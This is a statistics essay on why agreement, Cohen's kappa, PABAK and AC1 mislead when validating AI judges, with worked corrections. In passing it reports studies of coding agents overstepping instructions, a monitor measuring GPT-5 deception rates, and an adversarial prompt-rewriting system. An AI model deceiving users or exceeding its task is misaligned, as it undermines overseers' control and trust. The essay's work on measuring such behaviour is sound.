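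Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox matters more for estimating a failure rate. At the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when the two raters differ more in how often they say yes.

| | Similar rates | Different rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 25 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 15 | 35 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 25 | 5 |
| Both say no | 15 | 35 |
| First rater's share of "yes" | 60% | 60% |
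| Second rater's share of "yes" | 70% | 30% |
| Agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

If the first rater is a human, the second is a judge, and "yes" means a failure, then the true failure rate is 60% in both columns. The left-hand judge reports 70% and the right-hand judge reports 30%, yet the right-hand judge has twice the kappa. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that this is true in general. At the same level of agreement, raters who use the categories at similar rates get a lower kappa than raters who use them at different rates. This is because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Raters with different rates would match less often by chance, so the same number of actual matches counts for more.

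The paradox also arises when failures are rare. Suppose two judges each mislabel 100 of the 10,000 outputs in the running example, so both have 99% agreement. The first misses 50 failures and raises 50 false alarms. It flags exactly 100 outputs, so its estimated rate of 1% is correct, and its kappa is 0.49. The second catches every failure but raises 100 false alarms. Its estimated rate is 2%, double the true rate, and its kappa is 0.66. The second judge is arguably better because it finds every failure, but its estimated rate is less accurate despite its higher kappa.

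### The same records, sampled differently

Researchers can also change kappa just by changing how they choose the validation sample. Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, compared the diagnosis codes that four Canadian hospitals had recorded for 4,008 patients with what reviewers found in the patients' full charts. They calculated kappa on the random sample of 4,008, on a restricted sample of patients with a code for at least one of three conditions, and on balanced samples in which half the patients had the code for the condition being studied.

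| Condition | Random sample | Restricted sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Heart attack | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Heart failure | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

All the restricted and balanced samples came from the same random sample, so the coders, the reviewers and their decisions were the same. Yet kappa for all three conditions rises from "substantial" to "almost perfect" on the Landis–Koch scale when half the patients in the sample have the code.

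Besides changing the base rate, the balanced sample makes the codes seem to miss fewer heart attacks. Of the heart attacks that reviewers found in the charts, the codes missed 39% in the random sample but appear to have missed only 6% in the balanced one. Patients without the code greatly outnumber patients with it, so a half-and-half sample leaves out most of the uncoded patients, including most of those whose heart attacks the codes missed. An AI developer would get the same distortion from asking humans to check 200 outputs that the judge flagged and 200 that it didn't, then calculating kappa as if the 400 were a random sample.

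### Kappa in recent studies of AI judges

Some researchers now present kappa as the solution to misleading agreement figures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models with human labels on three benchmarks and used kappa as its main measure. On MT-Bench, where the judge says which of two replies is better, agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every model. The paper is right that 85% agreement sounds better than it is, but it wrongly attributes the size of the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement. With two labels, chance agreement is lowest, at 50%, when the labels are balanced. A judge with 85% agreement on balanced labels would therefore have a kappa of 0.70, but the best judge in the study had 0.51. The gap is more likely due to the agreement figures leaving out ties, which the kappas seem to include.

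Other studies find a kappa near zero and attribute it to the base rate. That explanation could be offered whenever one label is rare, so it needs checking against the counts.

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes a system that keeps rewriting a prompt until a small language model fails on it. Three larger models judge each reply, and a fourth settles split votes. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of replies, but their kappas ranged from −0.11 to −0.05. Khandelwal notes that each judge marked 90% to 97% of replies as failures, and recommends treating a near-zero kappa as a sign of skewed labels, not as proof that the judges' verdicts are unrelated.

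The verdicts are skewed, but the skew didn't force kappa down to these values. Khandelwal reports that one judge passed a single reply and the other two passed three each. The published percentages fit 30 replies (the size of the pilot study), not the stated 45. With 30 replies, they imply that no two judges passed the same one. If the two judges that passed three replies each had passed the same three, their kappa would have been 1 with the same skew. If the judge that passed one reply had picked one of another judge's three, that pair's kappa would have been 0.47 instead of −0.05. With so few passes, whether two judges look unrelated or moderately consistent can depend on one reply.

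How the replies were collected probably contributes too. The system stops at the first reply that its judges confirm as a failure, and the analysis seems to count one reply per starting prompt. If so, replies that the judges agreed were passes were excluded before kappa was calculated. These kappas also compare judges only with one another, so even a high value would not show that the judges were right.

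The second case has human labels and more at stake. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents overstep their instructions, for example by reading the wrong files or installing software that the task doesn't need. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, made four of the eleven measurements. To check it, three people labelled 200 agent runs, and Do and colleagues compared the majority label with the labels from Gemini and two other candidate judges. The table gives the results for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

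| What the judge looks for | Gemini: agreement | Gemini: κ | Claude: agreement | Claude: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong files | 96.5% | 0.85 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Not completing the task | 72.0% | 0.37 | 68.5% | −0.12 |
| Unneeded changes to the system | 92.5% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Excessive use of resources | 93.5% | −0.02 | 98.0% | −0.01 |

Do and colleagues describe the agreement on system changes and resource use as strong. They attribute the negative kappas mainly to the paradox Feinstein and Cicchetti described. Because violations are rare, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a few disagreements are enough to push observed agreement below it.

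Rarity can bring kappa close to zero, but it can't make it negative. Everything in the formula for kappa except J is positive, so kappa is negative only when J is. A negative J means the judge flagged a smaller share of the runs that humans flagged than of the runs that they passed. With agreement this high on 200 runs, kappa for system changes would have been above zero if Gemini and the humans had both flagged even one run. Since kappa was negative, they had no flagged run in common. The same is true of resource use, and of Claude on both measures.

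The exact split can be worked out in one case. Gemini and the humans disagreed about system changes on 15 runs, and a kappa of −0.01 fits only if one side flagged 14 runs and the other flagged one different run. Kappa would be the same whichever side flagged the 14. It was probably Gemini, because its flagged rate for system changes averages about 7.6% across the agents and task types in the main results, and 14 out of 200 is 7%. If so, the humans rejected all 14 of its flags, and its estimated rate on these runs was 14 times theirs.

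Using the same judge, Do and colleagues report that one agent made unneeded system changes in 53% of runs on one group of tasks. The 200 checked runs provide no evidence for that figure, though it may be right, since a judge can do better where violations are common. A reader who accepted the "paradox" as the explanation would have dismissed kappa, the only statistic that indicated the problem.

In the third case, kappa was high. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had four models reply to 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions. For each of the 64 replies, two people answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validated the user's delusion, and then settled their differences. Against these 448 answers, the judge models had kappas of 0.75 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 0.68 (Qwen) and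 0.56 (Kimi). Reese and colleagues conclude that the judges align closely with the humans.

They chose kappa over the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because they expected mostly "no" answers and, citing a 2019 conference paper, regarded kappa as robust to such imbalance. Kappa is robust in one respect, since a judge that always answers "no" gets a kappa of zero, but that judge's F1 score for finding "yes" answers is also zero. Both statistics change with the base rate. They converge as "yes" becomes rarer, because matching "no" answers, which count toward kappa but not F1, come to have almost no influence on kappa. In the running example, kappa is 0.32 and F1 is 0.34.

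Combining seven questions into one kappa can also raise it, because a judge gets credit for knowing which questions usually get a "yes". For example, two questions might have 100 replies each, with "yes" the right answer for 90 replies on one question and 10 on the other. A judge that always answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, without reading any replies, has a kappa of zero on each question but 0.80 when the 200 answers are pooled. The combined kappas in this study may be partly due to this effect, though nothing suggests that the judges were so crude.

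The separate kappas for each question are therefore more informative, and they range from 0.34 to 1.00. The three judges' majority vote had its highest kappa (0.97) on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help and its lowest (0.34) on whether it embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is more abstract and harder to judge. That is plausible, but kappa could also be low because one of the two answers was rare, and we can't tell these explanations apart from kappa alone.

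The verbal labels are also inconsistent here. Reese and colleagues call the two human raters' kappa of 0.80 both "almost perfect" and "substantial", while Khandelwal calls everything from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". More importantly, every message in the study came from a simulated user with psychosis, and Reese and colleagues list the lack of other users as a limitation. The judges' kappas would probably be different on ordinary conversations, where delusions are rare and replies that reinforce them are even rarer.

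### What kappa does measure

People disagree about whether kappa's dependence on the base rate is a defect. Werner Vach argued in *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (2005) that a measure of agreement should depend on the base rate. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke describe kappa as a comparison between the observed agreement and a comparator. On this view, if the comparator changes as failures become rarer, that change is part of what kappa measures.

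The running example supports Vach's view. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge flags 3,077 of every 100,000 outputs, and a human would confirm 80 of them. The judge and human hardly ever agree about which outputs are failures, and a kappa of 0.05 reflects that much better than 97% agreement does. The judge is as good as it was on the balanced sample, but picking out failures has become much harder.

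The hospital records also show that kappa can be informative about rare conditions. In Chen and colleagues' random sample, reviewers found dementia in 3.3% of the charts and weight loss in 3.7%. The hospital codes agreed with the reviewers on 98.7% of charts for dementia and 96.4% for weight loss, but kappa was 0.77 for dementia and only 0.19 for weight loss. The base rate can't explain this gap, because the two conditions were about equally common. The gap reflected a real difference in how well the codes captured each condition. Coding guidelines excluded weight loss in many cases, and the codes put its rate at 0.85%, less than a quarter of the rate in the charts.

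Critics of kappa sometimes overlook that a low value can reflect real disagreement about a rare category, even when overall agreement is high. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three people to classify 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.04, which Zec and colleagues treat as a failure of kappa and a reason to use another coefficient, Gwet's AC1. But one rater found no community trials, while the other two found four and six. The low kappa is therefore a better guide than the 84% agreement to whether these raters could be relied on to find community trials.

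Kappa measures how far the agreement between judge and human on a particular set of outputs goes from the level expected by chance towards perfect agreement. It can expose a judge that flags nothing, and it can help to compare judges on the same random sample. Vach's defence holds for kappa as a measure of agreement on that set, but not as a description of the judge itself, which would have to stay the same when the judge moves from the validation sample to real traffic.

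A kappa value does not show whether an estimated failure rate is right. In Kotte's audit, Zephyr was the model that estimated the share of hateful tweets exactly right, at 43.0%, yet its kappa was only about 0.45. When Kotte let it reason before answering, its kappa rose to about 0.57, but its estimate became four percentage points too high.

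## Why agreement and kappa cannot supply the correction

A wrong flagged rate is still useful if a reader can correct it. The Rogan–Gladen correction, π = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1), requires the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Many reports give only agreement, or agreement and kappa, so a reader might try to derive sensitivity and specificity from those figures.

### Agreement gives one equation in two unknowns

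Suppose a developer validates a judge on 1,000 outputs. Humans label 50 of them (5%) as failures, and the judge agrees with the humans on 97%. That leaves 30 disagreements, each either a failure that the judge missed or a sound output that it wrongly flagged. The agreement figure gives only their total:

0.97 = 0.05·Se + 0.95·Sp

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The table shows four of them and what each would imply if the judge flagged 4% of a new set of outputs.

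| Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.968 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.979 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.989 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 10% |

The same 97% agreement and 4% flagged rate are compatible with failure rates that differ more than elevenfold. The range is so wide because a judge with fewer misses and more false alarms flags a larger share of both failures and sound outputs, and each of these effects lowers the number of failures implied by a given number of flags.

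If the judge flagged only 3% of the new outputs, the range would run from zero to 7.5%, because false alarms alone could account for every flag. It is wider still if failures are rarer in the validation sample. With 1% failures and 97% agreement, a flagged rate of 4% fits any failure rate from 1% to 100%. (At the top of that range, the judge catches only one failure in 25 and every new output is a failure. Nobody would believe this, but the agreement figure doesn't rule it out.)

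Some reports also omit the failure rate in the validation sample. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that agreement always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so without that failure rate, readers can infer only that one of the two is at least as high as the agreement and the other is no higher. For the grader that OpenAI used to measure GPT-5's factual errors, the published agreement of 75% shows only that one is at least 75% and the other is at most 75%.

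The same problem arises in medical testing. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, describes two tests for a condition that affects 20% of patients. One has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75. The other is useless because it gives a positive result to 5% of patients whether or not they are ill. Both agree with the truth 77% of the time. If the better test were positive for 30% of a new group, the corrected prevalence would be 8.3%. The useless test's results cannot be corrected because its J is zero.

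Econometricians call a quantity "partially identified" when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. A range can still be informative. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied this approach to early COVID-19 data and ruled out some of the bolder speculation of the time, even though nobody knew the tests' exact accuracy. For the judge with 97% agreement, the answer is likewise a range, 0.9% to 10%, and whether that is good enough depends on the decision.

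*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) notes that a particular flagged rate can sometimes determine prevalence even though sensitivity and specificity remain uncertain. Suppose a reader knows how often the humans and the judge each flagged outputs in the validation sample. If the judge flags new outputs at the same rate as before, and its error rates haven't changed, the failure rate must also be the same. With a fixed agreement figure, no flagged rate determines the failure rate in this way, because the two error rates never offset each other.

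Figures in Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* show how much uncertainty is added when sensitivity and specificity are missing. The job-search company used a language model to classify about 4,000 records and had humans check about 100. The model labelled 56.4% as positive. Correcting for the measured sensitivity of 73.5% and specificity of 77.8% raised the estimate to 66.6%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 47.9% to 85.3%. If half the checked records were positive, agreement would have been about 76%. A reader with only that agreement figure could have placed the true share anywhere from 15% to 100%, even before allowing for sampling error.

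### Kappa is the same when misses and false alarms trade places

Kappa alone does not determine a test's sensitivity and specificity, which the correction requires. Biswas gives another pair of tests, one with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.82, the other with 0.99 and 0.68. At a prevalence of 20%, both have a kappa of 0.45. If each came back positive for 35% of a new group, the corrected prevalence would be 33% for the first and 4.5% for the second. Their agreement at the 20% prevalence does differ, at 80% and 74%, so a reader given both statistics could tell these two tests apart.

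Other judges remain indistinguishable even then. Here are two validation samples of 1,000 outputs each.

| | Judge that raises false alarms | Judge that misses failures |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 40 |
| False positives | 20 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 20 |
| True negatives | 940 | 940 |
| Failures according to the humans | 4% | 6% |
| Outputs flagged by the judge | 6% | 4% |
| **Agreement** | **98%** | **98%** |
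| **Kappa** | **0.79** | **0.79** |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.979 | 1.00 |
| Corrected rate when the judge flags 3% of new outputs | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Swapping false positives with false negatives is the same as swapping the human with the judge. Agreement stays the same because it only counts matches. Chance agreement, πq + (1 − π)(1 − q), also stays the same when π and q trade places. Kappa depends only on these two quantities, so it doesn't change either. It was designed for two raters of equal standing, whereas the correction treats one of them as the truth.

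A reader who guesses which table applies may make the estimate worse. If the judge is the one that raises false alarms, the true rate is 0.9%, and the raw 3% is 2.1 points too high. Correcting with the other judge's error rates gives 4.5%, which is 3.6 points too high. A wrong guess in the opposite direction is also worse than no correction. Even without this mistake, the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one, as shown in a 2003 analysis by Greiner that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites.

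This ambiguity affects published results. In Do and colleagues' study of coding agents, Gemini's best result as a judge was in detecting when agents read the wrong files, with 96.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.85 on 200 runs. Those figures fit either a judge that caught all 23 violations and raised seven false alarms, or one that caught 23 of 30 violations and raised no false alarms. If the judge flagged 10% of new runs, the corrected rate would be 6.3% in the first case and 13% in the second.

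*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of how well language models answer questions about statutes, publishes the full table comparing the judge's verdicts with those of humans. The judge rejected an answer that humans had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted an answer that humans had rejected in only 0.9%. If we count a wrong answer as a failure, the judge's sensitivity is 0.97 and its specificity is 0.85. Agreement is 88.3%, and kappa works out to 0.74. If this judge flagged 20% of another model's answers, the corrected failure rate would be 6.1%. If the 10.8% and 0.9% were swapped, agreement and kappa would stay the same, but the corrected rate would be 26.5%.

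The paper describes the judge as more stringent than the humans because it tends to reject answers that are factually consistent but underspecified. This description rules out the reversed table, but several other tables would still be consistent with the agreement and kappa.

Agreement and kappa also cannot supply the correction used in prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares with Rogan–Gladen. This method needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. When the validation sample is a random draw from the outputs being measured, it takes the judge's flagged rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeded the humans' in the validation sample. That excess is the false positives minus the false negatives, so swapping the two reverses its sign but leaves agreement and kappa unchanged. For the judges in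 the table, the excess is either plus or minus two points, so a flagged rate of 3% is corrected to 1% or 5%.

### Recovering the four cells

All these cases lack the humans' failure rate in the validation sample. If a report gives that rate along with agreement and kappa, a reader can recover the whole table, unless the rate is 50%. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) explain why in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Once the numbers of failures and non-failures are fixed, only two of the four cells can vary independently, and two suitable statistics can determine them. The steps for agreement and kappa follow, where π and q are the human and judge failure rates in the validation sample, not in the new data.

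1. Kappa is (A − Pe)/(1 − Pe). Solving this for chance agreement gives Pe = (A − κ)/(1 − κ).
2. Chance agreement is πq + (1 − π)(1 − q), which multiplies out to 1 − π − q(1 − 2π). Solving for the judge's flagged rate gives q = (1 − π − Pe)/(1 − 2π).
3. Adding π and q counts every true positive twice and every disagreement once, so π + q = 2TP + (1 − A), where TP is the share of outputs that are true positives. Therefore TP = (A + q + π − 1)/2.
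4. Sensitivity is TP/π. The remaining matches are true negatives, so specificity is (A − TP)/(1 − π).

For the judge that raises false alarms, A is 0.98, κ is 0.7899 and π is 0.04. Step 1 gives Pe = 0.1901/0.2101 = 0.9048. Step 2 gives q = 0.0552/0.92 = 0.06, and step 3 gives TP = 0.08/2 = 0.04. Sensitivity is therefore 0.04/0.04 = 1, and specificity is 0.94/0.96 = 0.979, as in the table. Changing only π, from 0.04 to 0.06, gives q = 0.04 and a sensitivity of 0.67, the values for the judge that misses failures.

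This calculation uses kappa only to find q. If a report includes the number of validation outputs the judge flagged, the reader can start at step 3 and ignore kappa.

The restriction on π matters because many validation samples are balanced on purpose. When half the sample consists of failures, chance agreement is 50% whatever the judge does, so kappa equals 2A − 1. On such a sample, 88.5% agreement always gives a kappa of 0.77, so reporting kappa alongside agreement adds no information.

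When π is just below 50%, the calculation is possible but unstable, because step 2 divides by 1 − 2π, which is close to zero. In Kotte's audit, where 43% of the tweets were hateful, Zephyr had 72.8% agreement and a kappa of about 0.45. From a kappa rounded to 0.45, a reader could infer only that Zephyr flagged between 43% and 49% of the tweets.

The formulas can also show that two figures don't belong together. *Beyond Case Law* mentions a kappa of 0.88 near where it reports 88.3% judge–human agreement, but that kappa compares two human raters with each other. A reader who combined the two figures with the humans' failure rate of 28% would calculate that the judge flagged an impossible 158% of the answers.

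All the figures must come from one table. If a developer reports a kappa averaged over 20 categories of failure, no single table can be recovered from it. Baygin and colleagues show that averaging distorts even a simpler calculation. Scores averaged over five parts of a test set implied a prevalence of 21.3%, when the true figure for the whole set was 20%.

### What rounding does to the recovered values

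Authors round their statistics, and small changes in these inputs can greatly change the recovered sensitivity. The next table uses the earlier judge, which has 97% agreement on a sample with 5% failures and flags 4% of the new outputs.

| What the reader knows | Possible sensitivity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and π exactly, no kappa | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.9% to 10% |
| Agreement and π exactly, kappa printed as 0.7 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 1.0% to 5.1% |
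| Agreement and π exactly, kappa printed as 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 2.7% to 3.1% |
| Agreement and π to the nearest per cent, kappa printed as 0.70 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.35% to 7.3% |

A kappa printed as 0.7 could be anything from 0.65 to 0.75, and each hundredth shifts the sensitivity by nearly four hundredths. A second decimal place appears to solve this problem only if the agreement and the failure rate are exact. Agreement printed as 97% could be anything from 96.5% to 97.5%, or 25 to 35 disagreements in 1,000, and a failure rate printed as 5% could be 45 to 55 failures. When all three figures are rounded in the ordinary way, the corrected rate is almost as uncertain as it was without kappa.

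Reporting counts helps far more than reporting extra decimals. Suppose the report lists 200 outputs in the validation sample, 10 failures, and 194 outputs on which the judge and the humans agreed. The six disagreements could include anywhere from zero to six failures that the judge missed, so there are seven possible tables. As the number of misses rises from zero to six, kappa is 0.75, 0.73, 0.71, 0.68, 0.65, 0.61 and 0.56. These values all differ, so a kappa printed to two decimals identifies the table. If the printed value were 0.70, at least one of the published figures would be wrong. With only one decimal, four of the seven tables would round to 0.7, and sensitivity could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9.

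Fazekas and Kovács automate this kind of search in a free software package, which treats each rounded score as an interval and looks for whole-number tables that satisfy all the intervals. Baygin and colleagues use the same approach on a test set with 100 positives and 900 negatives. An accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 fit nine tables when printed to two decimals, but only one when printed to four.

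Recovering the counts doesn't make them more informative. If the judge caught seven of the ten failures, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity still runs from 0.35 to 0.93. Calculating a confidence interval for the corrected rate is a further step, and it has to include this uncertainty.

An author who can supply enough detail for this reconstruction could print the four cells instead. In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US medical device regulator, asks for the two-by-two table and for fractions such as 490/500 beside the percentages. It also discourages using overall agreement or kappa alone.

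### Correcting from precision and recall

Some reports give precision and recall instead. These can be enough for a correction without specificity. The share of all outputs that the judge flags correctly is q·PPV, the flagged rate times precision. It is also π·Se, the failure rate times recall. Setting the two equal gives

π = q·PPV / Se

In the running example, the judge flags 3.77% of outputs, 21.2% of its flags are correct, and it catches 80% of failures. The formula gives 0.0377 × 0.212 / 0.80, or 1%, which is the true failure rate.

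The formula works only if the precision was measured on the same population as the flagged rate, because precision depends on how common failures are. On a sample that is half failures, the same judge has a precision of 96%. Using that precision with the flagged rate from real traffic gives 0.0377 × 0.96 / 0.80, or 4.5%, which is further from the true failure rate than the uncorrected 3.77%.

Lee and colleagues simulated this problem by fixing the tested model's true accuracy at 50% and varying the accuracy in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%, while keeping the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant. A correction based on the predictive values was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but Rogan–Gladen was not. Holding sensitivity and specificity constant favours Rogan–Gladen, because a real judge's may also change between datasets. Still, the simulation shows that precision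 does not carry over between datasets with different accuracies, even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Nearly all the required figures are available for OpenAI's GPT-5 deception monitor, which has a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. The formula therefore multiplies each flagged rate from real use by 0.81/0.84, or 0.96. This lowers the rate from 4.8% to 4.6% for o3 and from 2.1% to 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, so the correction appears negligible.

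But the precision and recall come from OpenAI's internal dataset, and the system card doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in it. Suppose the dataset had 500 deceptive and 500 non-deceptive conversations. With 84% recall, the monitor would have caught 420 deceptive conversations. With 81% precision, it would also have wrongly flagged about 99 non-deceptive conversations, or nearly 20% of them. Its false-flag rate can't be that high on real traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in total.

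The same calculation for other proportions gives the specificity each would imply. If recall and specificity carried over to real traffic, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give the following deception rates.

| Deceptive share of the internal dataset | Implied specificity | o3, corrected | gpt-5-thinking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.990 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 0.981 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
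| 20% | 0.951 | below zero | below zero |
| 50% | 0.803 | below zero | below zero |

Since a rate can't be negative, either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor's error rates on the dataset differ from those on real traffic. The second explanation is quite plausible, because people who build such datasets often include many positive cases and may choose negative cases that are hard to tell from positive ones. If so, the monitor's specificity would be higher on ordinary conversations than on the dataset, but we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

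Recall alone gives an upper limit on π. True positives can't outnumber flags, so π·Se is at most q, and π is at most q/Se. If the 84% recall holds on real traffic, at most 5.7% of o3's responses and 2.5% of gpt-5-thinking's were deceptive in the sense the monitor was meant to detect.

Applying the same precision to both models is also a problem. If the monitor has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, its precision must be lower on the model that deceives less. Suppose its precision was 81% on o3's traffic, which makes o3's deception rate 4.6%. The false positive rate is then just under 1%, and the corrected rate for gpt-5-thinking is 1.4%, not the 2.0% obtained by using 81% for both models. Only about 55% of the flags on gpt-5-thinking would be correct. On these assumptions, deception fell by about 70% while flags fell by 56%, so the flagged rates would understate the improvement.

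## Whether another summary statistic solves the problem

Researchers who find kappa misleading often replace it with another single number. The table shows the main alternatives at three failure rates for the judge in the running example, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The last column shows the same statistics for a judge that never flags anything. In the formula for AC1, m is the average of the human's and the judge's flagging rates, (π + q)/2.

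| Statistic | Formula | π = 50% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% | Never flags, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PABAK | 2A − 1 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (A − 2m(1 − m)) / (1 − 2m(1 − m)) | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Positive agreement, or F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Negative agreement | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Matthews correlation | J·√(π(1 − π) / q(1 − q)) | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 |
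| Balanced accuracy | (Se + Sp) / 2 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.5 |

PABAK and AC1 are higher for the useless judge than for the one that finds 80 of 100 failures. F1, the Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy are higher for the better judge, but only balanced accuracy stays the same when the failure rate changes.

### PABAK and AC1

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in 1993 to remove the effects of skewed labels on kappa. It keeps kappa's formula but fixes chance agreement at 50%, which gives (A − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 2A − 1, where A is percent agreement written as a proportion. PABAK is therefore percent agreement on a different scale and adds no information to it.

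Despite its name, PABAK differs from the kappa a judge would have on a balanced sample. For the judge in the example, PABAK is 0.94 and the balanced-sample kappa is 0.77. They differ because PABAK treats all matches alike. It is the kappa of an imaginary table in which the 80 true positives and 9,603 true negatives become 4,841.5 of each, so that the judge catches 96.8% of the failures. For the never-flagging judge, the same averaging produces a table in which it catches 99% of them.

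Byrt and colleagues also wanted researchers to report a prevalence index and a bias index with kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala define the prevalence index as the difference between the two kinds of match, (TP − TN)/N, where N is the sample size, and the bias index as the difference between the two kinds of mismatch, (FP − FN)/N. The bias index equals the error in the flagged rate. With these two indices and the agreement, a reader could reconstruct all four cells. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often leave out such extra indices.

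Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to stay close to percent agreement when raters agree on nearly everything. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement can approach 100% when one label dominates, but *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* attributes to Gwet the view that chance agreement should never exceed 50%. AC1 calculates it as 2m(1 − m), which is 50% when the labels are evenly split and falls towards zero as failures become rare. In the example, AC1 puts chance agreement at 4.7%, and kappa puts it at 95.3%. Because AC1 corrects for so little chance agreement, its value is 0.97, almost the same as the raw agreement.

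This can give careless raters a very high AC1. Suppose two people each flag a random 1% of outputs without reading any. They will agree on 98% of outputs. Their kappa is zero, but their PABAK is 0.96 and their AC1 is 0.98.

Zec and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. But AC1 can be high even when two raters never agree on a "no". In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, each rater answers "no" for five of 100 cases, but never for the same case. AC1 is 0.89 and PABAK is 0.80, while kappa is −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B instead, but it has the same weakness. In the running example, B is 0.97 for the real judge and 0.99 for the one that never flags.

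Researchers often attach the Landis–Koch labels to these statistics too. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this for AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same ratings by one pair of clinicians have a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

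### Studies that set kappa aside

A high PABAK or AC1 supports the claim that two raters usually gave the same label. That can be enough when a researcher only wants to show that exceptions were few. But a high value does not show that either rater can recognise an exception, as a judge of rare failures must.

*RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models in India, used PABAK to measure agreement between the validators who checked its translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The validators accepted nearly all the translations, so the paper omits kappa as uninformative and describes the PABAK values as "almost perfect". If there were two possible ratings, any agreement above 90% would get that label. Two validators who accepted every translation without reading it would get a PABAK of 1. The ratings support the claim that the validators found few bad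 translations, but PABAK adds no further support.

The choice of statistic can also hide good evidence. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied what happens when researchers tell AI judges to ignore citations and other signs of polish. The judges stopped favouring answers with citations, but some also began calling ties when one answer was better. Two people labelled several sets of answer pairs to establish which answers were better. Zhao and colleagues report raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 for these labels, and omit kappa because it can collapse when one label dominates. Every PABAK in their table equals 2A − 1, where A is raw agreement.

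On the set that matters most for the paper's argument, the two annotators agreed on all 100 pairs, and both preferred the more complete answer in 91. Kappa would have been 1, since skewed labels can't lower it when raters agree on every item and use more than one label. On another set, both annotators called 183 of 200 pairs equivalent, but they gave the same label to only one of the other 17. Those 183 pairs support the claim that most pairs were equivalent, but the PABAK of 0.84 doesn't show how rarely the annotators agreed on the rest.

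The choice matters more in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents on scientific tasks. Its best-known result is that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning records analysed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated these records by marking steps, such as a hypothesis or a piece of evidence, and linking them. Three experts then reviewed its annotations for 25 records.

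In the main text, Ríos-García and colleagues report that the experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a mean PABAK of 0.853. In an appendix, they report a kappa of 0.067. They explain that the experts marked nearly every annotation as correct, which lowers kappa, and that PABAK corrects for this imbalance.

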